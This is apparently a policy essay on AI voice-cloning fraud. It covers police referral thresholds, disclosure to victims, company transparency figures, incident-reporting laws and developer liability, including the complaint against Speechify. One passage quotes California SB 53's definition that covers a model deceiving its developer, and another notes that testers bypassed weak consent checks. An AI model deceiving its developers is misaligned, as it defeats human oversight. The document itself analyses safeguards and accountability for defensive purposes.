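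Canada has not yet changed its law. The Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require chatbot operators to disclose their criteria, "if any", for notifying police of a risk of death or serious bodily harm, and how often they did so. If a user expresses an intention to cause such harm, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The chatbot rules contain no duty to call the police, though the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* states that a new commission would issue guidelines on when to notify them. In October 2026 the responsible minister had no timeline for setting up the regulator, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*.

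British Columbia's government has sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That may be true, but nobody can show it, because nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the outcome would have depended on what the police did with the information.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, opposes lower thresholds for reporting users to police. Geist argues that they would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations, and that the same standards would presumably spread to email and text messages. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it followed its own process, and require companies to publish their standards and annual totals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy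 adds that reporting is a last resort, used only when harm is already close. The public is also divided. Months before the shooting, Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, described anger that OpenAI was referring users to police at all.

Geist is right about the danger of a low threshold, but following a process is a weak defence if the process applies the wrong test. OpenAI said it would now refer the account, which suggests that its old test required too much detail, even allowing for the pressure it was under when it said so, 16 days after the killings. The case doesn't show how low the threshold should be, because that depends on how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published that number.

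### Why fraud needs a different test

A test designed for shootings would rarely apply to a voice scammer, because even one who fakes a kidnapping usually has no hostage. The emergency exception in US law doesn't cover a threat to someone's savings either.

The victim should call the bank before the police, because a bank can sometimes recall or freeze a transfer if it acts quickly. If the US Stored Communications Act applies, a company may give a customer's name, though not the script or audio, to a private body such as a bank more freely than to the police. It should still share only what the bank needs to stop the payment.

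The evidence also differs from that in cases of threatened violence, where the company has to predict what someone will do. A fraud victim is often reporting something that has already happened, so the company can compare the recording with its logs. A match is much stronger evidence than an alert from a script filter, and the company can look for one without referring anyone on suspicion alone.

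A sensible threshold for referring fraud would therefore require strong proof but no minimum amount. The company would refer any fraud or attempted fraud that it had matched to a victim's report, but it would not refer someone only because a script resembled a scam. The same rule could apply to false voting instructions, with election officials confirming that the clip had reached voters.

A referral to police is worth making even after the money has gone. The three men charged in New York in November allegedly operated from 2024 to 2026, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs*, so information from an early victim might have protected later ones. To stay within the law, the company can tell police that it holds relevant records and explain what legal order they need to obtain them, without naming the customer.

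### What the two victims can learn

The person whose voice was cloned wants the company to disable the clone and needs to know how widely it may have been used. The person who was deceived wants their money back and the caller's name. Neither has a contract with the company, but both can reasonably expect an answer.

| Information | Person whose voice was copied | Person deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company found a match | Yes, after an identity check | Yes, after supplying the recording |
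| What the company did | That it disabled the clone and blocked the voice | That it acted against the account |
| The uploaded voice sample | In Europe, usually on request; elsewhere, if the company agrees | No |
| Scripts and other clips | A general description; details usually need an order | Only the clip they received |
| Customer's name and payment details | Court order | Court order |

In Europe, the GDPR gives the speaker more rights because a recording of someone's voice is that person's data. The speaker can ask for a copy, and the company must reply within a month, or within three in complex cases. The company can withhold parts if sharing them would infringe someone else's rights. The speaker can also ask the company to keep the recording for a legal claim instead of erasing it, which is often the better choice during an investigation.

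When someone reports that their voice has been cloned, the company should ask for a live recording of a new phrase and a second form of evidence, such as a video call, an identity document or a police report number. The recording isn't enough by itself because a scammer could produce it with the clone, and a stalker could do the same to learn what the company knows about the victim. The company should delete any documents once it has checked them. It can disable a suspicious clone before finishing these checks, but should disclose nothing until then. A person who was deceived by a clone doesn't need to prove ownership of a voice, and the original voicemail and a call record are enough to begin a search.

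Companies generally wait for victims to come forward, and an account holder can expect more notice than the person impersonated. ElevenLabs has a complaint form, but it does not promise in its policy to alert people when it discovers that their voices were cloned. On its EU page, it does promise to notify users whose accounts it restricts. OpenAI promises to warn users before giving their data to a government, unless the law forbids the warning or there are exceptional circumstances.

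European law may require more. The GDPR generally requires a company that holds personal data it got from someone else to inform the person concerned within a month. Exceptions apply where this is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the purpose of holding the data. Companies often don't know whose voice a customer uploaded, and identifying strangers by their voices would be intrusive and unreliable. But when the company already knows, because the voice belongs to a senator or the customer labelled the file with a full name, it should send a notice. As with suspensions, it can agree to a short delay if the police ask for one.

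### A family asks who cloned their grandson

Suppose that on 10 March a woman gets a voicemail that sounds like her grandson Daniel, calls back, and wires $9,000 for bail. Daniel was actually at work, and that evening the family asks a voice company whether the caller used its tool and, if so, who the caller was.

1. The company tells the family to call the bank's fraud line and the police immediately. It gives them a case number and preserves any records that may be relevant. It needs no proof of identity for this, because it isn't disclosing anything.
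2. It asks for the original voicemail file, the time of the call and the number displayed. It also asks Daniel himself whether it may compare his voice with uploaded samples, since his grandmother can't consent for him.
3. It searches its logs for the words in the voicemail and asks its resellers to do the same. The family can meanwhile run the file through a public classifier such as ElevenLabs', but a negative result on phone audio means little.
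4. If it finds the request, it tells the family that its model made the clip and that it has frozen the account. If it finds nothing, it states which dates and products it searched. If the request came through a reseller, it adds that it has told the reseller to preserve its records.

The company should answer the question about its tool within days, but it should not name the customer. The customer may be a victim of identity theft, and an angry relative might turn up at their door.

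The police need a subpoena to get the customer's name and payment details, and a warrant to get the script and audio. A detective can first send the company a preservation request. If the request is sent on 12 March, the company must keep the records until 10 June, or until 8 September if the detective renews it. The family can't make this request, so the company's own copy of the records protects them if the police are slow.

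If the police don't take the case, the family can sue the unknown caller and ask a court for a subpoena. A voice company's procedure might resemble OpenAI's. For civil cases, OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas from two California courts, or from elsewhere once a California court has endorsed them, but not by email. It warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, internet address or phone number. The family would have none of the account details needed, so the voice company should let the subpoena cite the case number from its first reply.

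If the Stored Communications Act applies, the family can use a civil subpoena to get the customer's name, which may be false, but generally not the script or audio. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data in civil cases, where it legally can and considers it appropriate, and this could give a scammer time to move the money. Legal fees could easily exceed $9,000.

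## What to tell the public and regulators

Answering one family privately does not protect the next person the scammer calls. Banks need to know which scripts criminals are currently using, voters need to know before they vote that a clip is fake, and regulators need to know whether a company's safeguards work.

The public and regulators need different disclosures. A public incident statement covers one clip or one group of offenders, and the company usually has to write it before it knows everything. Periodic figures, such as the number of accounts banned in six months, come too late to warn anyone but let outsiders judge the company over time. A report to an authority can include details that the company should keep from the public, such as a weakness it has not yet fixed.

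### Threat reports

OpenAI regularly publishes case studies of people who misused its models, and several involve impersonation. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. OpenAI estimated that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, Reuters reported (Sophia, 2026). Other accounts impersonated real lawyers and US law enforcement to target people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI's July report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), covers another Cambodian group, whose schemes included posing as police. OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed signals to other companies and the authorities.

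In these cases ChatGPT mostly supplied text. The networks described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), for example, used it for scripts, translation and messages to victims. A voice company would have to report other facts, such as whether the voice belonged to a real person and whether the caller used it live.

The format of OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) would suit a voice company. It has separate headings for the actor, what the actor did with AI, what the actor did without it, and the impact. OpenAI names the International Burke Institute as the organisation the accounts promoted, and says the campaign seems to have reached small audiences. Reporting a small impact is good practice, because an alarming account of a failed campaign can bring it the attention it failed to get. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October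 2026) also has a section on how a Russian operation created fakes.

Other developers publish similar material. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used the company's Claude model to help write romance-scam messages. Google's reports on misuse of Gemini concentrate on state-backed hackers and group them by country and attempted task. The closest precedent for impersonation comes from Microsoft, which in February 2025 named four people it accused of running a service that used stolen credentials to reach AI image tools and make fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft did not name the celebrities and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings.

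Threat reports can't show how common impersonation is, because the company chooses which cases to publish. A developer that writes about its three best investigations may have missed hundreds of other cases.

### Regular figures on abuse

Totals of banned accounts should fill that gap, but the published ones are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 in the six months before that (Anthropic, 2025). Abuse may have grown, Anthropic may have become better at finding it, or a few offenders may have opened accounts in bulk. In August 2025 Anthropic also described the count as bans for breaking its usage policy, but by January 2026 the description included its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. None of the totals shows how many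 bans concerned impersonation.

Anthropic publicly reported that it received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of those appealed. It also divides its reports of child sexual abuse material by how it found the material, so companies can clearly publish more detailed breakdowns if they want to.

Synthesia's figures are more relevant because the company makes video of people speaking. *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025) announced the company's first yearly transparency report, and *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) gives figures from the second.

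| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked automatically | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed automatically | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items reviewed by people | 792,586 | 382,792 or 441,086 |
| Items removed after human review | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals | More than 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | About 31% |

Voica gives two totals for human review in 2025 and does not explain the difference. Successful appeals more than tripled between the two years, from about 1,200 to about 3,900, while removals roughly doubled. Voica thinks the share of successful appeals is what one would expect from a good system, but Synthesia's automated checks may be making more mistakes, or users may have become more aware that they can appeal.

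Synthesia also closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025, about one for every 1,160 items it removed. That could mean that most violations were accidents or that the company is lenient. The published totals don't show which, and like Anthropic's, they don't separate cloned executives from crypto adverts or racist scripts. Voica also cites a 2026 test by the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, in which Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes and investment scams that several competitors generated. Such a test can be better evidence about impersonation than any of the totals, although this is the company's own account of a favourable result.

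ElevenLabs gives no numbers for bans or police referrals on its safety page. The EU's Digital Services Act requires many services to publish yearly moderation figures, with complaints sorted by type of illegal content. Adobe (2026) published its first such report in February, covering 2025. These reports leave out a lot of AI use because the act regulates services that store or share users' material. Anthropic, for instance, reports only on "certain features" of its Claude website. A clip that someone generates, downloads and plays over the phone could be missing from the figures.

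### The counts Senator Hassan requested

Senator Maggie Hassan's letters of 16 April 2026 to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED are the most precise public request for figures on voice cloning. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned over scams, and how many attempts at cloning without consent it had caught before and after the tool produced a clone (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She also asked how often people had tried to clone a "no-go" voice, how often they had succeeded, and what percentage of attempts the company stopped in real time. She asked LOVO nearly the same questions, but about "public figures" instead of no-go voices.

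Each count would be useful, but each could also mislead.

| Count requested | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users banned for scams | How much the company enforces its rules | One offender may have fifty accounts |
| Clones caught before generation | Whether the consent check works | It may include honest users whose recordings failed the check |
| Clones caught afterwards | How many got past the check | The company can count only those it found |
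| Attempts to clone blocked voices, and successes | How well the list works | It omits everyone who is not on the list |
| Share of such attempts stopped | A single figure to compare over time | It depends on the number of undiscovered successes |

A company's reported success rate can be well above the true rate because it counts only the failures the company finds. Suppose a company stops 980 attempts to clone blocked voices and later finds 20 clones that got through. It could report a success rate of 98 percent. But if it finds only one in ten of the clones it misses, 200 got through, and the true rate is 980 ÷ 1,180, or 83 percent. A company with worse detection would find fewer of its failures and could report a higher rate. Companies can solve this by having outsiders make a known number of attempts and publish how many the company stopped.

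The companies have published very little in reply. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* quotes ElevenLabs as saying it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards", including blocks on cloning celebrities and a mix of automated and human review. The statement contains none of the counts. LOVO, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond to Axios. Axios also noted that nobody had accused the four companies of wrongdoing. No later answers appear to be public, although the companies may have replied to Hassan privately.

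Hassan and other Democrats on the committee released a report on scams on 27 October. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026), describes the report's findings about federal agencies and mentions no voice company. A week later, Hassan said in Marketplace's *Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams* (2026) that the private sector had "a spotty record", but she talked about banks and social media platforms.

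The letters to ElevenLabs and LOVO set no deadline. Hassan had been stricter in December 2025, when she and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to general AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, and asked for answers by 14 January 2026 (Joint Economic Committee, 2025). The senators wanted yearly figures on violations for each model, divided by whether the company's own tools or an outside report had first revealed them. That division would be especially informative for voice cloning, because if victims and journalists discover most of a company's cases, its monitoring isn't working. The senators also asked whether Anthropic alerts the people whom its users impersonate, a question missing from the ElevenLabs letter.

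### The election accord and Senator Warner's letters

The accord that ElevenLabs and 19 other companies signed in Munich in February 2024 defined its subject well. It covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that "deceptively fake or alter the appearance ...", election officials and others, as well as false information about when, where and how to vote. That definition would have included the New Hampshire robocall.

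The eight commitments were weaker than the definition. Signatories promised to assess their models for this risk, seek to detect such content and respond to it appropriately. They also promised to work with each other and with civil society, support public education and be transparent about how they addressed the problem. But the accord listed publishing a policy as an example of transparency, so a company could keep that promise without disclosing any incidents.

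The accord contained no counts or deadlines, and signatories reported on themselves, so nobody had a clear way to judge the result. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to all the signatories to ask what they had done. According to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*, the Brennan Center concluded in February 2025 that companies had publicly adopted a range of measures but that their policies were often vague, uneven and hard to evaluate. That criticism is about how the companies documented their work and doesn't show how many harmful clips they stopped.

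On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote again, this time about the midterm elections (Warner, 2026). Biometric Update lists 17 recipients, including ElevenLabs, Synthesia, OpenAI and Google. Warner urged developers to share their detection methods with platforms and trustworthy news organisations, and to staff rapid-response channels where journalists and civil society groups could have suspect clips checked. He also wanted companies to give victims clear ways to report impersonation, to look for impersonation campaigns themselves, and to "contact victims promptly". For platforms, he proposed a public database of AI-generated media that broke their rules.

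His request about victims goes further than any of the six abuse policies compared earlier. It would help private individuals most, because they are less likely to learn that they have been impersonated. Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts was certain to hear about it when the campaign of Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, ran a radio advert with a synthetic version of her voice. Someone whose voice a scammer used to call their grandmother may not find out for weeks if the grandmother is too embarrassed to mention it.

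Warner asked companies to commit publicly to these measures but did not ask for numbers or set a date. A company could commit to every measure and still be as hard to assess as the signatories were in 2024. Hassan's counts would be a natural addition.

### Whether the law requires a report

Several laws require AI developers to report serious events to an authority. We can check whether they cover impersonation by applying them to two cases from earlier: a grandmother who loses $9,000 to a caller using her grandson's cloned voice, and the New Hampshire robocall. We assume that a specialist voice company made the tool in both cases.

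The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. These include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, "serious harm to property or the environment", and "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Misuse can count even if the tool works as designed. A $9,000 loss is probably too small to be serious harm to property, but the $129 million that prosecutors say three men took by impersonating executives might qualify. Cloning a voice without consent can also breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

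Even so, the voice company would probably not have to report either case. The general reporting duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems. The act counts systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" as high-risk, but a system's intended use depends largely on how its provider describes it. A company that sells narration software and forbids election interference is outside this category, even if a customer uses the software for that purpose.

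Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The act presumes this category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A large model that produces speech as well as text could be covered, but a specialist voice model probably isn't, since it is much smaller and does only one kind of task. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how to comply. Under the code, developers have 15 days to make a first report of serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, with shorter deadlines for deaths and attacks on infrastructure. They then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

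California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, who must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Fraud could only fall under the last category. The law mentions "theft by false pretense", which describes a voice scam, but only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The risk must also involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither case comes close to meeting these conditions, and the alleged $129 million scheme doesn't meet them either, because people ran it and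 the total covers many separate thefts.

China's rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover voice cloning, including text-to-speech and voice conversion. They apply to services offered in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. If a provider discovers that someone has used its service to make or spread false information, it must promptly correct it, keep the records and report to the internet regulator and other authorities. This rule would clearly cover a call like the one in New Hampshire. It applies less clearly to the $9,000 call, because it seems to be aimed at rumours that spread in public. But a separate article requires providers to keep records and report when they discover illegal content, however small the loss.

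| Rule | Who must report | $9,000 family fraud | False voting robocall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | No | No, unless the provider intended the system for influencing elections |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Not for a specialist voice model | Not for a specialist voice model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No | No |
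| China's deep synthesis rules | Providers of synthesis services in mainland China | Probably, as illegal content | Yes |

China's requirement that companies correct false information is the most useful idea here, because it helps the people who were deceived as well as the regulator. It is also the easiest to abuse, because if a government decides what is false, a company may have to "correct" satire or an accurate recording and hand over records about whoever made it. A democratic version could require the developer to correct only facts about its own product, such as whether its model made a clip, and leave election officials to correct false claims about the election.

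These AI laws let developers decide whether to disclose most voice fraud in the United States and Europe. The committee Democrats concluded that US partnerships with the private sector on scams remain fragmented and voluntary, ABC News reported. Hassan told Marketplace that a bill she introduced with Senator Rick Scott would centralise scam reports in the federal government. A central office would be more useful if it also recorded which AI tool the scammer used, when that is known.

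### Public incident databases

Public databases could collect that information without a new law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, including harm to property or a violation of human rights. Both test cases meet this definition, because it covers use and sets no minimum size. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. Governments and companies can use it as a template, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report.

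The OECD's public monitor relies on news coverage, and its entries can be vague. The OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026) has a summary, marked as AI-generated, that describes experts' warnings that scams will increase but identifies no particular victim, caller or tool. Using the number of entries to measure voice fraud would count articles like this one alongside actual thefts.

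Another collection, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from the public. Sharma and colleagues found that the technology was unknown in most of the incidents they studied, so developers could improve such databases considerably by adding the model's name and version when they have confirmed these in their logs.

### Weighing early disclosure

Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they publish, but few of them justify saying nothing.

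A public statement may alert the offenders. This matters most before the company has frozen the account, because an offender whose account has stopped working already knows that something is wrong. Accomplices may not know yet, so the company should ask the police whether it needs to withhold any details. It doesn't need to delay every warning. For example, it can privately warn banks about a scam script while detectives are still looking for the person who wrote it.

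Published details can also teach imitators. The words scammers use are usually safe to publish, because they help potential victims far more than they help other scammers, who have their own scripts. But the company should not disclose how a user got around a filter until it has fixed the weakness.

Naming victims does harm and has little benefit, unless the victim is a public figure whose impersonation is already public. Even without a name, a town, a date and the exact amount lost can identify a family to its neighbours and to other criminals, who often target people who have paid once. The company should ask victims before publishing any of these details, and a range such as "between $5,000 and $10,000" is usually precise enough for the amount.

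The most serious risk is misidentifying where a clip came from, such as wrongly confirming that a genuine recording is synthetic. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because other people will give their own answer in the meantime, as the unnamed source did in the New Hampshire case. A prompt statement from ElevenLabs that separated what it had confirmed from what it was still checking would have been more reliable than that source.

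Companies also stay silent to avoid embarrassment, a less respectable reason. A developer that publishes its failures looks worse than a competitor that hides them, even if its safeguards are better. Common rules on what to count would reduce that disadvantage, and so would news coverage of companies that don't publish their figures.

The company should publish a statement if the same offenders have several victims, if the harm is continuing and the public can protect itself, if a false clip about an election has reached voters, or if the case exposes a failure that affected other customers. For the $9,000 fraud, it may be enough to answer the family privately and include the case in the company's next regular figures.

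### A model incident statement

The following example uses the false withdrawal announcement from the earlier 24-hour timeline. Here the candidate is a mayor seeking re-election, and the voice company has found the request in its logs.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Statement 1, Sunday, 10:30 pm. Our investigation continues. |
| What people heard | Since about 6 pm, calls and an online clip have carried a voice like the mayor's, announcing the mayor's withdrawal. |
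| Correct information | Election officials confirm that the mayor is still a candidate and that voting will go ahead on Tuesday. |
| Source of the audio | Our speech model made it. We found the request in our records, and the words and pauses match. |
| What we don't know | Who used the account, who sent the calls, and how many people received them. |
| Other versions | The account made six versions. We know of one in circulation. |
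| Our safeguards | The mayor's voice was not on our blocked list. We are checking why our script filter missed the message. |
| What we have done | We froze the account at 8:20 pm, preserved its records and gave platforms our findings. |
| Who we have told | The mayor's office, state election officials and the police. |
| What you can do | Keep any voicemail, note the time and number of the call, and report it to your election office. |
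| Contact | A monitored address for journalists, platforms and anyone with a copy of the clip. |
| Next update | Monday, 7 am, or earlier if we find a mistake in this statement. |
| Corrections | None so far. |

The statement should keep the field for what the company doesn't know, even though it's the field lawyers and press officers will most want to delete. Without it, readers tend to assume that the account holder made the calls. The statement also admits that a safeguard failed but doesn't explain how, which gives the company time to repair it.

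If the company finds no matching request, the "source" field should instead list what it searched. For a fraud, the company would replace the correct information with a warning about the story the callers tell, and would omit the name of the person whose voice they copied.

Later updates should follow a schedule that the company announces in advance, so that silence doesn't look like an attempt to bury the story.

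| Stage | False election clip | Continuing fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | As soon as a second person approves the finding | To banks at once; to the public after the company freezes the accounts |
| While harm continues | Every morning and evening until the polls close | Weekly |
| Correction of an error | Within an hour, to everyone who received it | The same day |
| Explanation of what failed | Within two weeks of the vote | Within two weeks of fixing the weakness |
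| Longer investigation | Every four weeks | Every four weeks |
| Final account | Within 60 days of closing the case | Within 60 days of closing the case |

The last two intervals come from the EU's code for general-purpose models, so a developer that already follows the code could use one schedule for regulators and the public. The final account should give the time between the first report and the suspension, the number of clips the customer made, and any change to the developer's safeguards. If the customer is about to go on trial, the developer may have to delay parts of the account, but it should publish the rest on time and say what is missing and why.

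## Liability when a developer fails to act

Suppose a bank tells a voice company on Monday that one of the company's customers has cloned an executive's voice and used it to steal from the executive's firm. The company ignores the report, and on Thursday the same customer uses the same clone to steal from a second firm. Both firms can complain about how the company designed its product, but only the second can complain about how it responded to the report, because nobody had warned the company about this customer before the first theft.

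In the United States, the second firm would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to make one business pay for a stranger's crime, especially when the victim was not its customer and lost only money. The bank's report would help the firm's case because the developer could no longer argue that Thursday's theft was unforeseeable.

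The firm might also accuse the company of aiding the fraud, but the US Supreme Court set a high bar for such claims in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that they knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. Ignoring a report that names one account and one theft is riskier than failing to act on a general awareness that scammers use voice tools, because the report gives the company much more specific knowledge.

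### The FTC's proposal on suppliers

In October 2022, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule against posing as a government or a business. The draft would also have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities", or tools, for doing so, even if the supplier did not know about the scam. Read literally, this clause could have covered a company that printed letterhead for a customer who turned out to be a fraudster. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), several participants in a 2023 hearing objected that the draft did not explain when the agency would apply the clause. Some wanted it to cover only suppliers who knew about the scam.

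The FTC left the clause out of the final rule, published on 1 March 2024, and asked for comments on a narrower version. The narrower version would cover anyone who supplies goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for impersonation. A company has "reason to know" something if a reasonable company would have concluded it from the same facts. The bank's report on Monday would give the company reason to know about the customer it named. It is less clear whether general warnings would be enough. Every voice company knows that some of its customers are scammers, so if that knowledge were sufficient, every voice company would be liable.

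The FTC also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but it does not appear to have adopted either change. The current rule therefore covers a scammer who claims to be from the tax office, but not one who claims to be the victim's grandson. It does not cover the company whose tool produced the voice in either case.

The omission matters mostly because it limits refunds and penalties. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering victims' losses in court. The FTC expected the new rule to make refunds much faster and to allow civil penalties. To pursue a toolmaker, the agency has to rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, under which refunds are slower and a first violation usually carries no penalty.

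Section 5 of the FTC Act can still apply to a developer that fails to act. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable for software that let users create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters had used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and the company kept the service running despite repeated complaints. The court treated this as the company's own unfair conduct, even though users had entered the false details. A voice tool that accepts anyone's recording is a close parallel, although a fraudster using a cloned voice still has to persuade someone, while a cheque takes money directly from an account.

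The agency has since become less willing to bring such cases against AI companies. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of supplying the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside the resulting order and concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation. The FTC is therefore unlikely to apply a broad version of the same theory to cloned voices.

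### The claims against Speechify

In its July 2026 complaint against Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to take enforcement action. The complaint is not a lawsuit, and none of the recipients has to act on it. Its main claims rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act and similar state laws.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. The federation applies this test to Speechify's email-only accounts, its unverified consent box and its paywalls, which testers easily got around. Its argument is strongest on whether consumers can avoid the injury, because the people whose voices scammers clone usually have no account with Speechify and so cannot protect themselves by using it carefully. On whether the benefits outweigh the harm,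 the federation argues that better checks are cheap and widely available, but it does not estimate what they would cost Speechify or how many honest users they would turn away.

The evidence of injury is weaker. The federation cites the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to imposter scams in 2025, but that total includes calls with no synthetic voice, and the federation identifies no victim of a clone made with Speechify. The law allows regulators to act on likely injury, so the claim doesn't require an identified victim, though one would make it much stronger. The federation partly makes up for this lack of evidence by arguing that Speechify has known about its weak consent check since Consumer Reports' March 2025 assessment.

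Deception is a separate claim. A company commits it by misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Speechify Studio asked users to read a set script aloud but accepted a recording of different words. The federation argues that a reasonable customer would take the script for a real identity check and trust the product more because of it. It makes the same argument about the consent box and the paywalls.

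Deception is easier to prove, since a regulator can repeat the test, but it protects the customers who saw the script prompt rather than the scam victims, who never saw it. It also gives companies a reason to promise nothing, because a company that offers no safeguards and claims none hasn't deceived anyone. Unfairness is therefore the better basis for liability to people who aren't customers, while deception is more useful for making companies keep the promises in their policies.

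The federation's most damaging evidence is Speechify's marketing. A 2022 company blog post promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator" for pranks and entertainment, while the product labelled the voice "Mr. President". The federation found no sign that Obama had agreed. Speechify's website also advertised that users could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling a loved one's voice. These statements are hard to reconcile with Speechify's terms of service, which forbid deceptive clones made without consent.

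### State likeness and forgery laws

The federation also asks three states to investigate under newer laws on synthetic voices and images.

| State law | What it forbids, according to the federation | Main difficulty in applying it to Speechify |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's digital forgery law | Creating or distributing a forged likeness without consent, with heavier penalties for fraud | Prosecutors would have to prove the company's own criminal intent |
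| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Making a person's voice available while knowing that the use is unauthorised | A user who falsely claims consent gives the company an excuse |
| Washington's House Bill 1205 | Knowingly distributing a deceptive likeness in order to defraud, harass or do something else unlawful | A scammer's intent is not the company's, and the law exempts many online services |

The Obama voice is a stronger basis for a claim under these laws than anything users did, because Speechify chose that voice itself. But the blog post dates from October 2022, before any of the three laws took effect, so a case would depend on whether Speechify kept offering the voice after they did.

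Tennessee's law also makes toolmakers liable for supplying software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The federation does not discuss this clause. Speechify could answer that its primary purpose is reading text aloud, which is plainly true for most of its customers.

### Whether Section 230 protects a voice company

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It is the main reason people defamed on a social network usually cannot sue the network. The protection does not cover content that the service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing.

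The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify creates the audio. A user supplies a few seconds of sound and some text, and Speechify's model turns them into new speech. The federation relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a court denied protection to a housing site that required users to answer discriminatory questions. The site had "materially contributed" to what made the listings illegal. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The claim concerned the product's design and did not depend on what anyone had published.

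Speechify does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, but its best defence is that it did not contribute to the illegality, which is the test from *Roommates.com*. A voice model reads a bedtime story and a ransom demand in the same way. The user chooses the voice and the words, and these are what make a clip fraudulent. In *Roommates.com*, the court protected the site's open comment box, where users could write whatever they liked.

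Earlier impersonation cases also favour the defence. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted offensive adverts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran repeatedly told the company about the adverts, but the court held that Section 230 protected it even after those warnings. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former partner used fake profiles on a dating app to send strangers to his home. The man reported the profiles many times and argued that the app was defectively designed, but he lost.

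If a court treats cloned audio as the user's content, the company may not be liable for ignoring a report. But AOL and Grindr displayed material that users had written, while a voice company synthesises the sound that deceives the victim. The federation probably has the better argument on that point, and its case is strongest for the Obama voice because the company chose the speaker.

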